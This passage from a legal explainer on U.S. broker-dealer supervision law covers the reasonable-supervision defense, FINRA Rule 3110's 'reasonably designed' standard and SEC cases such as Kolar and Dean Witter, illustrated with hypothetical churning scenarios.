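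Catalano considers the 1969 reading a serious mistake. He thinks the clauses can only excuse people, so failing to satisfy the defense does not by itself mean that someone failed to supervise. The text seems to support him. The owner of a two-person brokerage might have no proper system and still supervise very well by sitting next to his only salesman and looking at every order. Catalano also thinks that clause (ii) limits an individual's responsibility to the duties he accepted under the firm's procedures, so the SEC cannot add more afterward.

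In most cases the same evidence will settle both the charge and the defense, and the Dean Witter judge largely considered them together. The defense probably helps most when an individual did what good procedures required of him and the staff accuse him of not doing something extra. Without the defense, the parties would argue about whether a reasonable manager would have telephoned the customer. The defense lets him reply that the procedures sensibly gave that job to somebody else. How much this helps him depends on how far the SEC insists on "utmost vigilance" regardless of what the procedures say.

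### The branch manager's case, three ways

On the original facts, the hypothetical branch manager does not satisfy clause (ii). His firm probably does not satisfy clause (i), because its procedures set no deadline for reading the reports and nobody checked whether he read them. If a few facts were different, one problem could exist without the other.

Suppose the procedures had given the manager ten days to review each report, required him to telephone customers with unusually high costs, and had a reviewer at head office read his notes every month. The retired customer's account first appears on the report for the third month. He telephones her, and she says she is happy, as the representative has coached her to. Unsatisfied, he questions the representative and asks head office to stop the trading, which it does by the end of the fourth month. If her costs built up evenly over the year,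 she has paid about $33,000 instead of $100,000. The representative has still churned the account and she has still lost money, but the defense should succeed for both the manager and the firm because the procedures could reasonably be expected to catch churning and everyone followed them.

Without the exception reports, the manager's only duty is to sign the daily list of about 300 trades, in the order in which they happened. Even if he reads it carefully, he is unlikely to notice that one account is turning over twelve times a year, because its trades are scattered among everyone else's. The commissioners criticized Paine Webber for relying on the same sort of list. The firm therefore fails on clause (i). The manager's defense fails too, because it requires both clauses, even though he did everything his employer asked. He can still contest the charge itself by arguing that he supervised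 reasonably with the tools he had, and he would have a decent case. The executives who approved the procedures would be in more trouble. Schapiro describes a 1990 case in which the SEC held a senior vice president liable because his job was to develop compliance procedures, and the firm had none sufficient to detect the abuses.

Finally, if the firm has good procedures but the manager ignores the reports, he fails clause (ii). Whether the firm also fails depends on what head office knew. If the reviewer found the manager's notes missing month after month and did nothing, the firm had reasonable cause to believe that he was not following the procedures. If he had instead invented notes of telephone calls, the firm could probably keep the defense, unless the SEC insisted on the literal reading, which makes the firm answer for his failure anyway.

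If a firm writes very demanding procedures to make sure it meets clause (i), clause (ii) becomes harder to meet. Nowak and colleagues warn their clients that staff may be unable to follow overly restrictive procedures when an investigation becomes complicated.

### Routes around the defense

The defense applies only "for the purposes of this subparagraph (E)", so it covers only the SEC's supervision charge and fines for failure to supervise in the SEC's own proceedings. It protects individuals as well as firms because Section 15(b)(6)(A) refers back to subparagraph (E). It covers the fines because the U.S. Code authorizes them for failure to supervise "within the meaning of" Section 15(b)(4)(E).

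The most important gap in the defense is the SEC's power under subparagraph (D) to discipline a firm for an associated person's willful violation, which Congress left intact in 1964. "Willfully" is easy to satisfy here. In the Sutro credit case, the commissioners found it enough that the salesmen had intended to do the acts that broke the rules. In the version of the example where the defense succeeds, the firm could still be sanctioned under subparagraph (D). It can argue that its good supervision makes a sanction unnecessary in the public interest, as firms did in the 1940s.

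The SEC can discipline an individual only for his own acts and omissions, so it cannot hold a branch manager responsible for a representative's fraud in the way it can a firm. Catalano begins his article by saying that the 1964 amendments relieved well-supervised firms of administrative liability for their employees' violations, but he later accepts that the amendments did not rule out a case against such firms under subparagraph (D).

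The customer cannot recover her losses under Section 15(b)(4)(E), which only authorizes the SEC to impose sanctions. She may be able to use Section 20(a), which makes the violator and whoever controls him liable "jointly and severally", so she could collect the full amount from either. She would first need a claim against the representative under the Exchange Act, such as fraud. She would not have to prove that the controlling person knew about the fraud or caused it. The controlling person would have to rely on Section 20(a)'s own good-faith defense.

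Good supervisory procedures would be useful evidence of good faith, but meeting the test in Section 15(b)(4)(E) would not be conclusive. According to Catalano, the prevailing view is that the good-faith defense is meant to protect individuals, not companies, though some courts have let companies use it. If the plaintiff sues the firm under the common law as the representative's employer, good supervision is not a defense.

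FINRA can charge a firm under its own supervision rule without any underlying violation, because the rule requires members to have a reasonable system at all times. Even if every representative at the invented firm had broken no rules, FINRA could object that nobody checked whether the branch manager read his reports. States also have their own laws, and Catalano notes that in Delaware the regulator may infer a failure to supervise from the violation itself, which comes close to the automatic liability that Congress wanted to protect careful supervisors from.

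Congress has sometimes been more lenient toward supervisors than it was in 1964. In 1988 it added Section 21A to the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC ask a federal court to penalize people who trade on inside information and those who control them. The maximum penalty for the trader is three times the profit gained or loss avoided. For the controlling person, it is the greater of that amount and $1 million, before inflation adjustments. So if a representative makes $200,000 from a tip, he faces a penalty of up to $600,000 and his firm faces up to $1 million.

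Section 21A(b)(1) allows a penalty against a controlling person only if the SEC "establishes" one of two things. The first is that the controlling person knew or recklessly disregarded that the trader was likely to break the law, and failed to take appropriate steps to prevent it. The second is that the controlling person knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain or enforce the written procedures against insider trading that the law requires of broker-dealers and advisers, and that this failure substantially contributed to the violation. The burden of proof is on the SEC, and carelessness is not enough. Section 20(a) does not apply in these actions, and no one can be penalized under Section 21A solely for employing the trader.

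A manager who left exception reports unopened out of laziness could lose a case under Section 15(b)(4)(E), but his laziness alone would not justify a Section 21A penalty. The SEC would have a much stronger case for that penalty if he had read a report of suspicious purchases made just before a series of mergers and done nothing about it. A supervisor who satisfies the reasonable-supervision defense is unlikely to have been reckless and should rarely face a Section 21A penalty. The higher threshold applies only to Section 21A penalties, so the SEC could still seek to suspend or bar the careless manager under Section 15(b) over the same insider trading.

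## What does "reasonably designed" mean in the rules that use it?

The reasonable-supervision defense matters only after someone has broken the securities laws. Rules that require "reasonably designed" procedures apply all the time, so a regulator can enforce them even when nobody has cheated a customer. The owner of a two-person brokerage who sits next to his only salesman might well defeat an SEC supervision charge. But if he has no written supervisory procedures, he violates FINRA Rule 3110 even if the salesman is honest.

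FINRA has long treated poor procedures as an offense in their own right. FINRA's *XI. Supervision*, the sanction guidelines in force until February 2019, recommended a fine of $1,000 to $37,000 for deficient written supervisory procedures and $5,000 to $73,000 for failure to supervise. Whether the deficient procedures had allowed a violation to happen or made it hard to tell who was responsible for what affected only the penalty. In a settlement described on the legal news site Mondaq, FINRA treated a broker-dealer's failures to test its supervisory controls and document the results as violations in themselves.

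The standing duty is also broader than the defense, which concerns only the kind of misconduct that took place. Rule 3110 covers the firm's whole securities business. When firms asked whether an earlier version of the rule applied only to retail sales, the NASD (1989) answered that it also covered the back office, corporate financing and trading. The NASD expected the retail procedures to be longer, partly because more detailed regulations apply to retail sales.

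### From "assure" to "reasonably designed"

Before 1988, the NASD's rule required written procedures that would enable a firm to supervise its people properly "to assure compliance" with the law. Read literally, the rule set a standard no firm could meet, because any violation would show that the procedures had not assured compliance.

The NASD rewrote the rule because it was worried about representatives selling securities from places that their firms did not regularly examine and that had no qualified supervisor nearby. The first draft, which the NASD (1988) sent out for comment in February, added a list of minimum requirements but kept the word "assure". After the NASD received 44 comment letters, its revised draft, *Proposed Rule Amendments* (1988), instead required firms to have a system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance".

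The NASD softened other parts of the draft in the same way. Its February proposal required firms to have "assurance" that their supervisors were properly qualified, while the revised draft required them to make "reasonable efforts" to determine this. The annual review, originally meant to ensure compliance, now had to be reasonably designed to assist in achieving it.

The NASD listed the seven most significant changes it had made after reading the comments, and the new standard was not one of them. It called the two drafts "substantially similar". It may never have understood "assure" as a guarantee, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to a concession. The first explanation seems more likely to me, but only because nothing in the drafts suggests a dispute over the word.

 

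The firms that the rule would bind then approved it in a mail vote, and the SEC approved it in October 1988. The NASD (1988) gave firms six months to prepare, and the rule took effect in April 1989. The standard has changed little since then. When FINRA replaced the NASD rule with Rule 3110 in December 2014, it kept the phrase "reasonably designed", and the SEC described some of the new rule's basic requirements as identical to the old ones.

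Under the 1988 wording, a regulator has to examine a firm's procedures and ask whether a sensible person would have expected them to work. Neither a violation nor a year without one is proof either way.

### What a firm must have under Rule 3110

FINRA lists seven parts that every supervisory system must have:

1. written procedures
2. a qualified principal responsible for each type of business
3. registration of each office according to what happens there
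4. someone with authority to supervise in each office
5. an assigned supervisor for each representative and principal
6. reasonable efforts to determine that supervisors are qualified by experience or training
7. a compliance meeting or interview for every representative and principal at least once a year

Some of these requirements leave no room for judgment. A firm that skips the annual meeting has broken the rule, however good the rest of its supervision is. But meeting all seven is not enough, because the system as a whole must be reasonably designed.

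Fixed requirements can also become outdated. In 1989, the NASD told firms that they had to hold the annual meeting in person, not by telephone or video conference. Ten years later, it accepted both if representatives could ask questions live. FINRA now accepts a recorded webcast if the firm can confirm that each person attended all of it and can get timely answers to questions. The general standard needed no such revisions, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology.

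The written procedures must cover customer complaints and correspondence as well as trades. They must also keep conflicts of interest from compromising supervision, such as when a representative brings in a lot of revenue or the supervisor shares in it. The regional manager at E. H. Rollins had the second kind of conflict, because he took 25 percent of the profit on business he was supposed to supervise. Firms also need a process to identify possible insider trading and market manipulation in their own accounts and those of their employees and certain relatives, and they must investigate suspicious trades promptly.

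Firms must then check that all this is happening. They generally have to inspect supervisory offices every year and other branches at least every three years, and write a report on each inspection. The inspector cannot work at the office or report to anyone who does, unless the firm's size or business model makes this impossible and the firm documents why.

Rule 3110 puts these duties on firms, but FINRA also enforces it against individual supervisors. In *Department of Enforcement v. Christopher Cacace* (2025), a hearing panel found that a supervisor had not responded reasonably to red flags of excessive trading by four representatives. The panel fined him $5,000, suspended him from supervising for 30 business days and required him to requalify as a principal.

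### How the NASD explained the standard

In Notice to Members 99-45, the NASD (1999) accepted that a supervisory system "cannot guarantee firm-wide compliance with all laws and regulations". The system must, however, be "a product of sound thinking and within the bounds of common sense", given the particular firm's business. This gives firms little guidance, and the NASD admitted that it was difficult to be more specific, but its examples are more helpful.

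The NASD distinguished compliance guidelines, which tell representatives what the rules are, from supervisory procedures, which tell supervisors how to check that representatives follow them. A compliance guideline on options might list what a representative must find out about a customer before recommending an options trade. The matching supervisory procedure would tell the supervisor to look up the customer's income, net worth and trading experience in the account forms, decide whether the trade was suitable, and take specified steps if it was not. A firm may therefore have excellent guidelines but no supervisory procedures.

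According to the NASD, procedures are not reasonable if they merely recite the rules or omit what the firm will do about a problem. If a report shows unusually heavy trading in a customer's account, the firm must require someone to examine the account. The invented firm does not meet this standard because it required the branch manager to review the exception reports but did not tell him what to do about the accounts on them.

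Unchanged procedures can also become unreasonable when the law changes or the firm enters a new business. The NASD expected a firm that makes markets every day to update its procedures before a new market-making rule took effect, but the firm could wait to update them for a change in someone's job title.

A firm may use a system that someone else designed, such as software that detects excessive trading. But it must decide for itself that the system is current and reasonably designed, which may mean monitoring whether the software works. A firm also cannot satisfy the rule by naming a supervisor who lacks the power to supervise. The NASD gave the examples of a principal who cannot see the documents he needs and one who is not allowed to act against a representative who ignores the firm's guidelines.

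### The same phrase in other rules

Congress used the phrase again in 1988, when it added what is now Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act. Broker-dealers must have written procedures reasonably designed, considering the nature of their business, to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, meaning facts that would matter to investors and are not yet public. A firm that advises on mergers might bar its bankers from discussing deals with its traders, while a firm that only sells mutual funds would need much less.

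Rule 206(4)-7 imposed a general requirement on investment advisers when it took effect in February 2004, according to the SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*. The rule's text, available in Counsel Stack's *Compliance procedures and practices*, makes it unlawful for a registered adviser to advise clients unless it has adopted and implemented reasonably designed written procedures. The adviser must also review the procedures every year and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Because the SEC made the rule under the Advisers Act's antifraud section, an adviser with inadequate procedures violates an antifraud provision even if it has deceived nobody.

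The SEC first proposed that advisers' procedures should aim to prevent violations of the federal securities laws generally, but the final rule covers only the Advisers Act and the SEC's rules under it. The rule can still be demanding. Stradley Ronon (2020), a law firm, describes an SEC order against FWCM, an adviser that had supervisory procedures but none specifically for Rule 144A securities, which are privately placed and generally resold only to large institutions. The SEC censured the firm and ordered it not to violate Rule 206(4)-7 again.

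The compliance obligation in Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires broker-dealers that make recommendations to retail customers to have written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the regulation as a whole. A firm without such procedures violates the regulation even if all its recommendations were good. The SEC also uses "reasonably designed" in Rule 15c3-5, which covers automated trading.

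| Rule | What the procedures must prevent or achieve | Who must act | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(g) | Prevent misuse of material nonpublic information | Registered broker-dealers | Missing, poorly designed or unenforced procedures, even if nobody trades on inside information |
| Rule 206(4)-7 | Prevent violations of the Advisers Act and SEC rules under it | Investment advisers that are registered or should be | Advising clients without such procedures, an annual review or a chief compliance officer |
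| Regulation Best Interest's compliance obligation | Achieve compliance with Regulation Best Interest | Broker-dealers that make recommendations to retail customers | Missing, poorly designed or unenforced procedures, even if the recommendations are good |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules | FINRA member firms, through their supervisors | A poorly designed system, unenforced procedures, or the lack of any required part |

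The difference between "prevent" and "achieve compliance" probably matters little, because "reasonably designed" qualifies both. Who can enforce the rule matters more. The SEC can bring a case directly under Section 15(g), Rule 206(4)-7 or Regulation Best Interest, whereas FINRA is the main enforcer of Rule 3110. One gap can also breach several rules, so if the hypothetical firm has no workable procedure for catching excessive trading, it has a problem under both Regulation Best Interest and Rule 3110.

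### A two-person firm and a 5,000-person firm

Suppose two firms face the same risk, that a representative will churn a retired customer's account. The first firm consists of an owner and one representative. The second employs 5,000 people, including 3,000 representatives and 150 branch managers. Each representative places 15 trades a day, as in the invented branch.

The owner of the small firm does not need surveillance software or a compliance department. He can read all 15 of the representative's trades every afternoon, which takes a quarter of an hour at one minute per trade. Once a month, he can use a spreadsheet to add up each customer's trading costs over the past twelve months. He then calls anyone whose costs exceed 5 percent of the account's average value and writes down the conversation. The retired customer's costs, about $8,300 a month on an account worth roughly $400,000, would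 cross that line in the third month.

The same method would not work at the large firm. Its representatives place 45,000 trades a day, and reading them all would take 750 hours, or the work of about 94 people on eight-hour days. Even then, the reviewers could easily miss the churning. The large firm needs software that calculates costs for every account. If it has 300,000 accounts and the software flags one in 200, each branch manager gets ten a month, which is manageable.

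The large firm must also supervise its supervisors, which takes more work than it does at the small firm. Someone has to notice when a manager is late with his reviews, cover for him when he is away, and check that the software is receiving data from every account. The firm also has to visit its offices. The NASD pointed to the SEC's case against NYLIFE Securities. About half of the firm's roughly 6,300 representatives worked in off-site offices with fewer than five people. The SEC found the firm's supervision inadequate because it had not made an unannounced examination of one representative in seven years.

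The small firm has a different weakness, a lack of independent supervision. The owner also has customers, and nobody is senior enough to review his trades. FINRA's exception to the ban on self-supervision would probably apply, but he must document why he needs it and how his arrangement otherwise meets the rule. A sensible solution would be to pay an outside consultant to review his trades every quarter. He may also be reluctant to question a representative who brings in half of the firm's income. At the large firm, a branch manager with the same conflict can pass review of the account to someone whose pay does not depend on it.

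The owner of a small firm still needs procedures, because the NASD required every firm to have a tailored system "regardless of its size or complexity", but those procedures could fit on a few pages.

### A copied procedure and a usable one

A firm that copies its procedures from a template might end up with something like this:

> Supervisors will monitor customer accounts for excessive trading, as prohibited by applicable rules, and will take appropriate action where necessary.

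Either of the two firms could adopt this sentence, which suggests that it was not designed for either one. It does not identify a reviewer or a report, and it leaves "appropriate action" undefined. The hypothetical branch manager could claim to have complied by signing the daily lists.

The NASD expected procedures to tell the supervisor which reports to review, how often, what to do about suspicious activity and how to document the work. A procedure for the large firm that does this might read:

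> By the tenth business day of each month, the branch manager reviews the cost report, which lists every account whose trading costs over the past twelve months exceed 5 percent of its average value. He calls each listed customer at the number in the firm's records and asks what the customer understands about the trading and its cost. He enters the date, the customer's answers and his decision in the review log. If he cannot explain the trading, he refers the account to the regional supervisor within two business days. On the fifteenth business day, the regional supervisor checks the log and follows up on any missing entries.

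Under this procedure, the retired customer's account would appear on the third month's report. If the manager ignored the report, the regional supervisor would see the gap in the log before the end of the fourth month, and ten reports would not pile up unread.

The NASD accepted procedures that tell a supervisor to initial order tickets and daily trade lists, but initials show only that he had the documents in front of him. FINRA is stricter about reviews of emails and letters. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant regulatory issues, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Rule 3110 has no equally detailed provision for trades, but a firm would be wise to keep similar records for them. A log of what customers said is harder to fake than initials, although a dishonest manager could still invent the calls.

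The detailed procedure does expose the firm to more criticism. If the manager makes his calls on the twelfth business day, he has plainly broken it, whereas nobody could show that he was late under the copied version. But keeping the wording vague to avoid that criticism would itself breach Rule 3110.

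## How do regulators and judges decide whether supervision was reasonable?

Even a good procedure can be applied badly, and most contested supervision cases depend on what the person applying it did. The statute offers no test beyond the word "reasonably" and the terms of the defense, so judges and commissioners have worked out the rest case by case. They have been much harder on supervisors who dismissed a specific warning than on firms that failed to think of a precaution.

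### What judges and commissioners ask

Regulators and judges first ask whether any of the firm's procedures dealt with the kind of violation that happened. They then ask who was responsible for applying those procedures, and whether that person had the authority, information and time to do it. Finally, they look at which red flags reached the supervisor and what the supervisor did about them.

Regulators and judges consider a person's authority when deciding how much supervision to expect. The SEC's *In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (2002) discusses an earlier case, *Trujillo* (1989), about an administrative assistant to a branch manager. The manager reserved the power to dismiss, suspend or fine a salesperson, while Trujillo watched the office and told the manager what he saw. The commissioners found that Trujillo's supervision had been reasonable in the circumstances, but did not rule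 that he was too junior to be a supervisor.

The manager in the Dean Witter case over the elderly customers in Hayward is an example of a supervisor with enough time and information. According to the SEC judge's findings, he had about 24 representatives and between 50 and 70 order tickets to review each day, about an hour's work at one minute per ticket. He also received a monthly computer report of accounts that exceeded set limits on trades, commissions or turnover. He had to look into those accounts, question the representative and contact any customer whose account appeared regularly on the report.

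How much care a supervisor must take depends on what he has been told. Without any sign of trouble, his supervision must be reasonable but need not be exemplary. Once he learns of possible wrongdoing, the test is still reasonableness, but he must respond with "particular vigilance". The SEC's commissioners put it more strongly in *Kolar*, saying that supervisors must act decisively whenever someone brings an irregularity to their attention. A breach of the firm's own policy can be enough, even if it doesn't violate the securities laws.

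### Judging by what the supervisor knew

Schapiro's point about hindsight concerned individual supervisors. The judge in the Dean Witter case applied the same rule to a firm, holding that its procedures "cannot be judged in hindsight". He quoted another commissioner, who had warned her colleagues against mistaking "the cleverness of a wrongdoer" for a failure of supervision. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that people find it hard to avoid judging in hindsight, even when told to.

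The Hayward file illustrates the difficulty. In August 1993, a compliance analyst asked the branch manager about trading with borrowed money in the account of Pearl Huey, a 76-year-old retired anesthesiologist. Someone had typed on the inquiry that Huey watched the stock channel all through every trading session, but the analyst did not know who. The manager telephoned Huey and later testified that she told him she enjoyed trading and followed the market in the newspaper and on television. After he reported that Huey was satisfied and that he had suggested she borrow less, the analyst dropped her concerns.

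Years later, the parties to the case agreed that Huey's home had no cable television, which makes the typed note absurd. The analyst did not know this, and an experienced manager had told her that he had looked into the account. The SEC judge thought it reasonable for her department to rely on the manager.

The rule against hindsight protects supervisors from being judged on information that emerged later, but it gives much less protection to those who already had the information, or who could have obtained it with a telephone call and did not try.

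### Kolar and the tax return

George Kolar oversaw Dean Witter's four offices in the Detroit area, which had 120 representatives. On Friday, August 14, 1992, he took a call from Michael Czerny, who sold insurance and estate planning to Dean Witter customers on behalf of another company. Czerny accused Dean Turner, a representative in the Troy office, of "selling away," or selling investments outside the firm without its approval. The investments were notes from Lease Equities Fund, which leased equipment to small businesses.

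Kolar wrote down what he heard, and the judge reproduced his notes in the SEC's *In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (1999). The notes list three customers and record that Czerny had a copy of a tax form showing a $57,000 payment to Turner in 1991.

Kolar reported the allegation to the regional director, Thomas O'Neil, who consulted a company lawyer and then told Kolar to interview Turner and examine his tax return. Kolar and the Troy branch manager, Raymond Basile, met Turner the following Tuesday for two or three hours. Turner said that he had invested in the notes but never sold them. He produced what he said was his 1991 return, and the two managers found on it about $57,000 of interest or dividends from Lease Equities' parent company, which fitted his story. They did not ask him about the three customers or copy the return. The two managers and O'Neil then agreed by telephone to drop the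 matter.

Turner's accountant later supplied the return he had actually prepared. It showed $34,282 in wages from the parent company, reported the $57,000 as business receipts, and listed only $28,927 in total interest and dividends. Turner kept selling the notes until the scheme collapsed in 1995. The SEC estimated investors' losses at $10 million to $14 million.

Kolar had a stronger defense than the size of the losses suggests. He reported the allegation promptly and did what his superior asked after taking legal advice. O'Neil had come across about six cases of selling away in 37 years, and in most of them the representative confessed when managers confronted him. Even the enforcement staff's expert agreed that confrontation usually works, and he called Turner's ability to withstand it from two managers "very unique". Kolar's own expert thought his conduct was more than reasonable.

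The commissioners found that Kolar had "abdicated his supervisory responsibility". A supervisor cannot rely on a suspect's unverified word or, in circumstances like these, on documents the suspect supplies to clear himself. Kolar could have called the three customers, questioned Turner's sales assistant, asked Czerny for the tax form, or checked whether Turner had ever obtained the firm's approval to invest in the notes. The staff's expert said only that Kolar should have taken at least one more step.

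One such step, checking the firm's own records, would have taken little effort. The SEC judge found that those records showed transfers before August 1992 between Lease Equities or its parent and the accounts of all three customers Czerny had named. Kolar's expert argued that it would be inappropriate to ask customers about investments they held elsewhere, but he accepted that a firm has a right and a duty to ask about anything on its own books. If Kolar had checked the records, his expert would have had little reason to object to calling the customers.

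Kolar also argued that selling away does not in itself violate the securities laws, so the warning was not about a violation. The commissioners answered that the supervision charge is meant to prevent future violations. They did not decide how far Kolar could be held responsible for unrelated misconduct by Turner, because the later frauds grew out of the same sales that Czerny had reported.

The supervisor then raised the reasonable-supervision defense. Dean Witter trained its representatives, reviewed their mail, sent account statements directly to customers and required an annual questionnaire about outside activities. The SEC's commissioners held that these routine measures did not help him, because if Czerny was right, they had already failed. A supervisor who receives a specific warning therefore has to defend the procedures he uses to deal with it and cannot rely on the routine ones.

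This reading is fairly demanding because the wording of the defense refers to whether people are following the procedures, not to signs of fraud. But the text leads to the same result in Kolar's case. The firm required representatives to disclose their outside investments every year. If Czerny was telling the truth, Turner was very likely not complying, so Kolar had reason to doubt that one of the procedures he relied on was working.

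The SEC suspended Kolar from supervisory work for six months and fined him $20,000. Basile, who had sat through the same interview, settled for three months out of the industry, a further nine months without supervisory duties and a $5,000 fine.

### What Dean Witter had not thought of

Dean Witter won its own case over the Hayward accounts. The staff had a list of precautions that the firm could have taken, which came mostly from its expert, Norman Padgett:

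- The compliance department could have had the power to stop trading itself. Padgett thought the existing system allowed four months to pass between an irregularity and a proper response.
- Regional managers could have reviewed a branch manager's conclusions about accounts that kept appearing on the compliance department's lists.
- New branch managers could have received a prompt briefing on representatives with compliance problems.
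- The firm could have telephoned or written to customers to check the income and investment goals on their forms.
- Its software could have flagged accounts with too much money in one stock.

The firm's experts replied that they knew of no brokerage firm that had required most of these measures between 1990 and 1994, and Padgett conceded this for several of them. One expert added that a flag for concentrated accounts would pick out so many that the surveillance would stop being useful. The SEC judge dismissed the list as speculation with the benefit of hindsight.

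Padgett also testified that the reports had given Henry Auwinger, the Hayward manager until September 1994, all the information he needed, and that a reasonable manager would have used it to stop the churning. This helped the firm a great deal, because it meant that the procedures had worked until Auwinger had to act on them. Auwinger had already settled, so the judge did not decide whether he had supervised reasonably.

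The judge may have given industry practice too much weight. In negligence law, an entire industry can be careless, as a federal appeals court held in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. Briefing a new manager on the representatives who worry the compliance department would take little effort, and the lack of any requirement to do so in 1994 does not show that expecting it was unreasonable. The firm's stronger defense is that it did not depend on such a briefing, since its analysts kept asking about the accounts after the manager changed.

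The firm's way of checking answers was another weak point. When an analyst asked about an account, the representative filled in much of the reply, including the customer's goals and the share of trades he had recommended, and the branch manager signed it. Some of the evidence that cleared Michael Oberholzer, the representative in the case, therefore came from Oberholzer himself, and the analysts generally did not verify it. This looks uncomfortably close to what the commissioners would not accept from Kolar. But unlike Kolar, who was himself responsible for checking the facts, the analysts relied on a licensed manager who had that responsibility.

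### Peterson's first months in Hayward

Dennis Peterson replaced Auwinger on September 13, 1994. For about six weeks, he also spent around 40 percent of his time running a satellite office that had no manager. While he was there, an experienced assistant manager reviewed Hayward's order tickets.

In October the compliance analyst asked him about the retirement account of Leona Svogar, one of the elderly customers. When he didn't reply, she sent a second inquiry. In December, dissatisfied with another of his answers, she took the matter to the regional sales manager, who insisted on a fuller investigation. On January 17, 1995, Peterson restricted trading in the accounts. There were still a few purchases in Svogar's accounts that spring, which Oberholzer said she had requested, and in May Peterson wrote to him again. Only sales were allowed in the accounts unless a customer asked for a purchase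 and Peterson approved it before Oberholzer entered it.

The staff accused Peterson of missing warning signs both before and after the regional manager stepped in, citing the inquiries, many forced sales to repay borrowed money, and Oberholzer's breaches of the trading restrictions. The SEC judge found that nothing before the analyst's memorandum called for special vigilance and that Peterson responded reasonably afterward.

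The trading figures also helped Peterson. Under Auwinger, the account of another customer, Anne Marie O'Connor, had turned over at an annual rate of 13, close to the invented retired customer's 12. Because O'Connor's account used a lot of borrowed money, it needed a return of 77.9 percent to break even. During Peterson's tenure, there was one purchase in the account, and its debt fell from $90,608 to $19,568 within a year.

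The judge was generous to Peterson over the spring purchases. Peterson never called Svogar about them, because they had already gone through and she had not complained after receiving the paperwork. Her son testified that she had earlier assured Peterson, at Oberholzer's request, that she was happy with her accounts. A commissioner applying *Kolar* strictly might have expected a call, since the evidence that Svogar had asked for the purchases came from Oberholzer. But Peterson had already cut the trading to a fraction of its earlier level, and he tightened the restriction when he discovered the purchases.

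### Gorgia and the clearing firm's complaints

Robert Gorgia had far more warning than Kolar or Peterson. He was the chief financial officer of Leeb Brokerage Services, a New York firm that opened a Santa Monica office for two representatives, Ronald Bloomfield and John Martin. They specialized in penny stocks, cheap and speculative shares that promoters can easily manipulate. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ronald S. Bloomfield* (2014) dealt with all three men, but only Gorgia faced a supervision charge in that appeal, because the commissioners found that Bloomfield and Martin had broken the law themselves by selling unregistered shares to the public.

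The sales were very large for such a small firm. One group of customers, led by a stock promoter and his relatives, sold 381.8 million shares for $38.8 million. Another customer, a company registered in the Caribbean, sold shares for $46.1 million and sent more than $40 million of that to Liechtenstein. Martin never asked for documents showing where customers got their shares. He thought the people behind the Caribbean company were honest partly because one was a Stanford graduate who wrote books.

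Leeb used a larger firm, Pershing, to process its trades. In March 2005, Pershing closed six of the two men's accounts because the trading looked suspicious. It told Gorgia that the men were not completing its questionnaires on low-priced shares. In September, Pershing's chief compliance officer came to New York to explain her concerns to Gorgia and Leeb's president. In December, Pershing ended the relationship. Before then, Gorgia had gone to inspect the California office, found the files too disorganized to audit, and left without finishing.

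Throughout, Gorgia relied on what Bloomfield and Martin told him. He never called their previous firm, which had stopped doing business with their penny-stock customers. He also told regulators and his firm's board that things were better than they were. When asked why he had not reported the problems, he said he was not a "whistleblower".

Gorgia's main excuse was that Leeb's president had thwarted him, but he had testified that his authority was "unfettered" and included the power to dismiss Bloomfield and close the office. The commissioners mentioned in a footnote that he worked only 20 hours a week, but did not treat this as a reason to expect less of him. They might have seen it differently if he had asked for more time or staff and the president had refused.

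The defense failed for two reasons. First, Leeb had no procedures that would reasonably have caught unregistered sales. It had not told its representatives what to ask a customer who wanted to sell a large block of an obscure stock or which warning signs to look for, it had no reliable way for supervisors to pick out trades to investigate, and it had not updated its procedures when it opened the California office. Second, Gorgia had neglected duties that the procedures did give him, such as reviewing wire transfers and Pershing's monthly reports.

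The SEC's commissioners said that no single step was essential, but they listed things Gorgia could have done and objected that he had done "virtually nothing". They fined him and barred him from the industry, with a right to apply after two years for a job that involved neither supervision nor ownership. The president had settled for a twelve-month supervisory suspension and a $50,000 fine, but Gorgia's sanction also reflected a finding that he had helped the firm break the rules on reporting suspicious activity.

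### A chief executive whose subordinates missed deadlines

The judge's decision in the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas R. Delaney II and Charles W. Yancey* (2015) concerned a much larger firm and a less shocking violation. Penson Financial Services was one of the biggest U.S. clearing firms, which process and settle trades for other brokers. It also lent out customers' shares. If a customer sold shares that Penson had lent and the borrower did not return them in time, an SEC rule required Penson to buy or borrow replacements by the opening of trading on the sixth business day after the sale.

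Penson's standard lending contracts gave borrowers until the end of that day. The stock-lending department at first tried to enforce the SEC's earlier deadline, but the borrowers resisted. Its head, Michael Johnson, then chose procedures that missed the deadline, knowing that they sometimes broke the rule. Penson committed at least 1,500 such violations in three years.

The staff charged Yancey, Penson's chief executive, with failing to supervise Johnson and Thomas Delaney, the chief compliance officer. It was hard to determine who supervised Johnson, because he worked for Penson's parent company during the period and appeared on its organization chart. The judge found that Delaney was a cause of the violations and fined him $20,000, but cleared Yancey.

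Several of the SEC judge's findings would help any chief executive in Yancey's position. Penson had a compliance department of more than 23 people and a routine for implementing new rules that included meetings with the affected departments, memoranda and training. The only quantified benefit from the late purchases was $59,000, compared with about $77 million of revenue in the stock-lending department. Only 0.12 percent of the 83.6 million sales that might have involved lent shares were potentially linked to a violation. A chief executive looking at the firm's overall results would have had little reason to notice a problem.

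A small percentage of problem trades does not always show that supervision was reasonable, since the trades in one churned account are also a tiny fraction of a large firm's total. The percentage is a stronger defense for someone at the top of the firm than for the person whose job was to watch the process where the problem occurred.

### When the rule itself is unclear

A supervisor can also escape liability if it would be unfair to expect him to have recognized the underlying conduct as a violation. In *Upton v. SEC* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York considered a rule requiring brokerage firms to calculate each week how much money to set aside to protect customers. Upton's firm paid down certain loans just before the calculation and borrowed the money again right afterward, which reduced the amount it had to set aside.

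The SEC treated this as a violation and held that Upton had failed to supervise properly. The court threw out the order, holding that the SEC could not punish Upton under an interpretation it had not reasonably communicated. The firm had complied with the rule's literal wording, and the SEC had known about the practice for years without clearly telling the industry that it objected.

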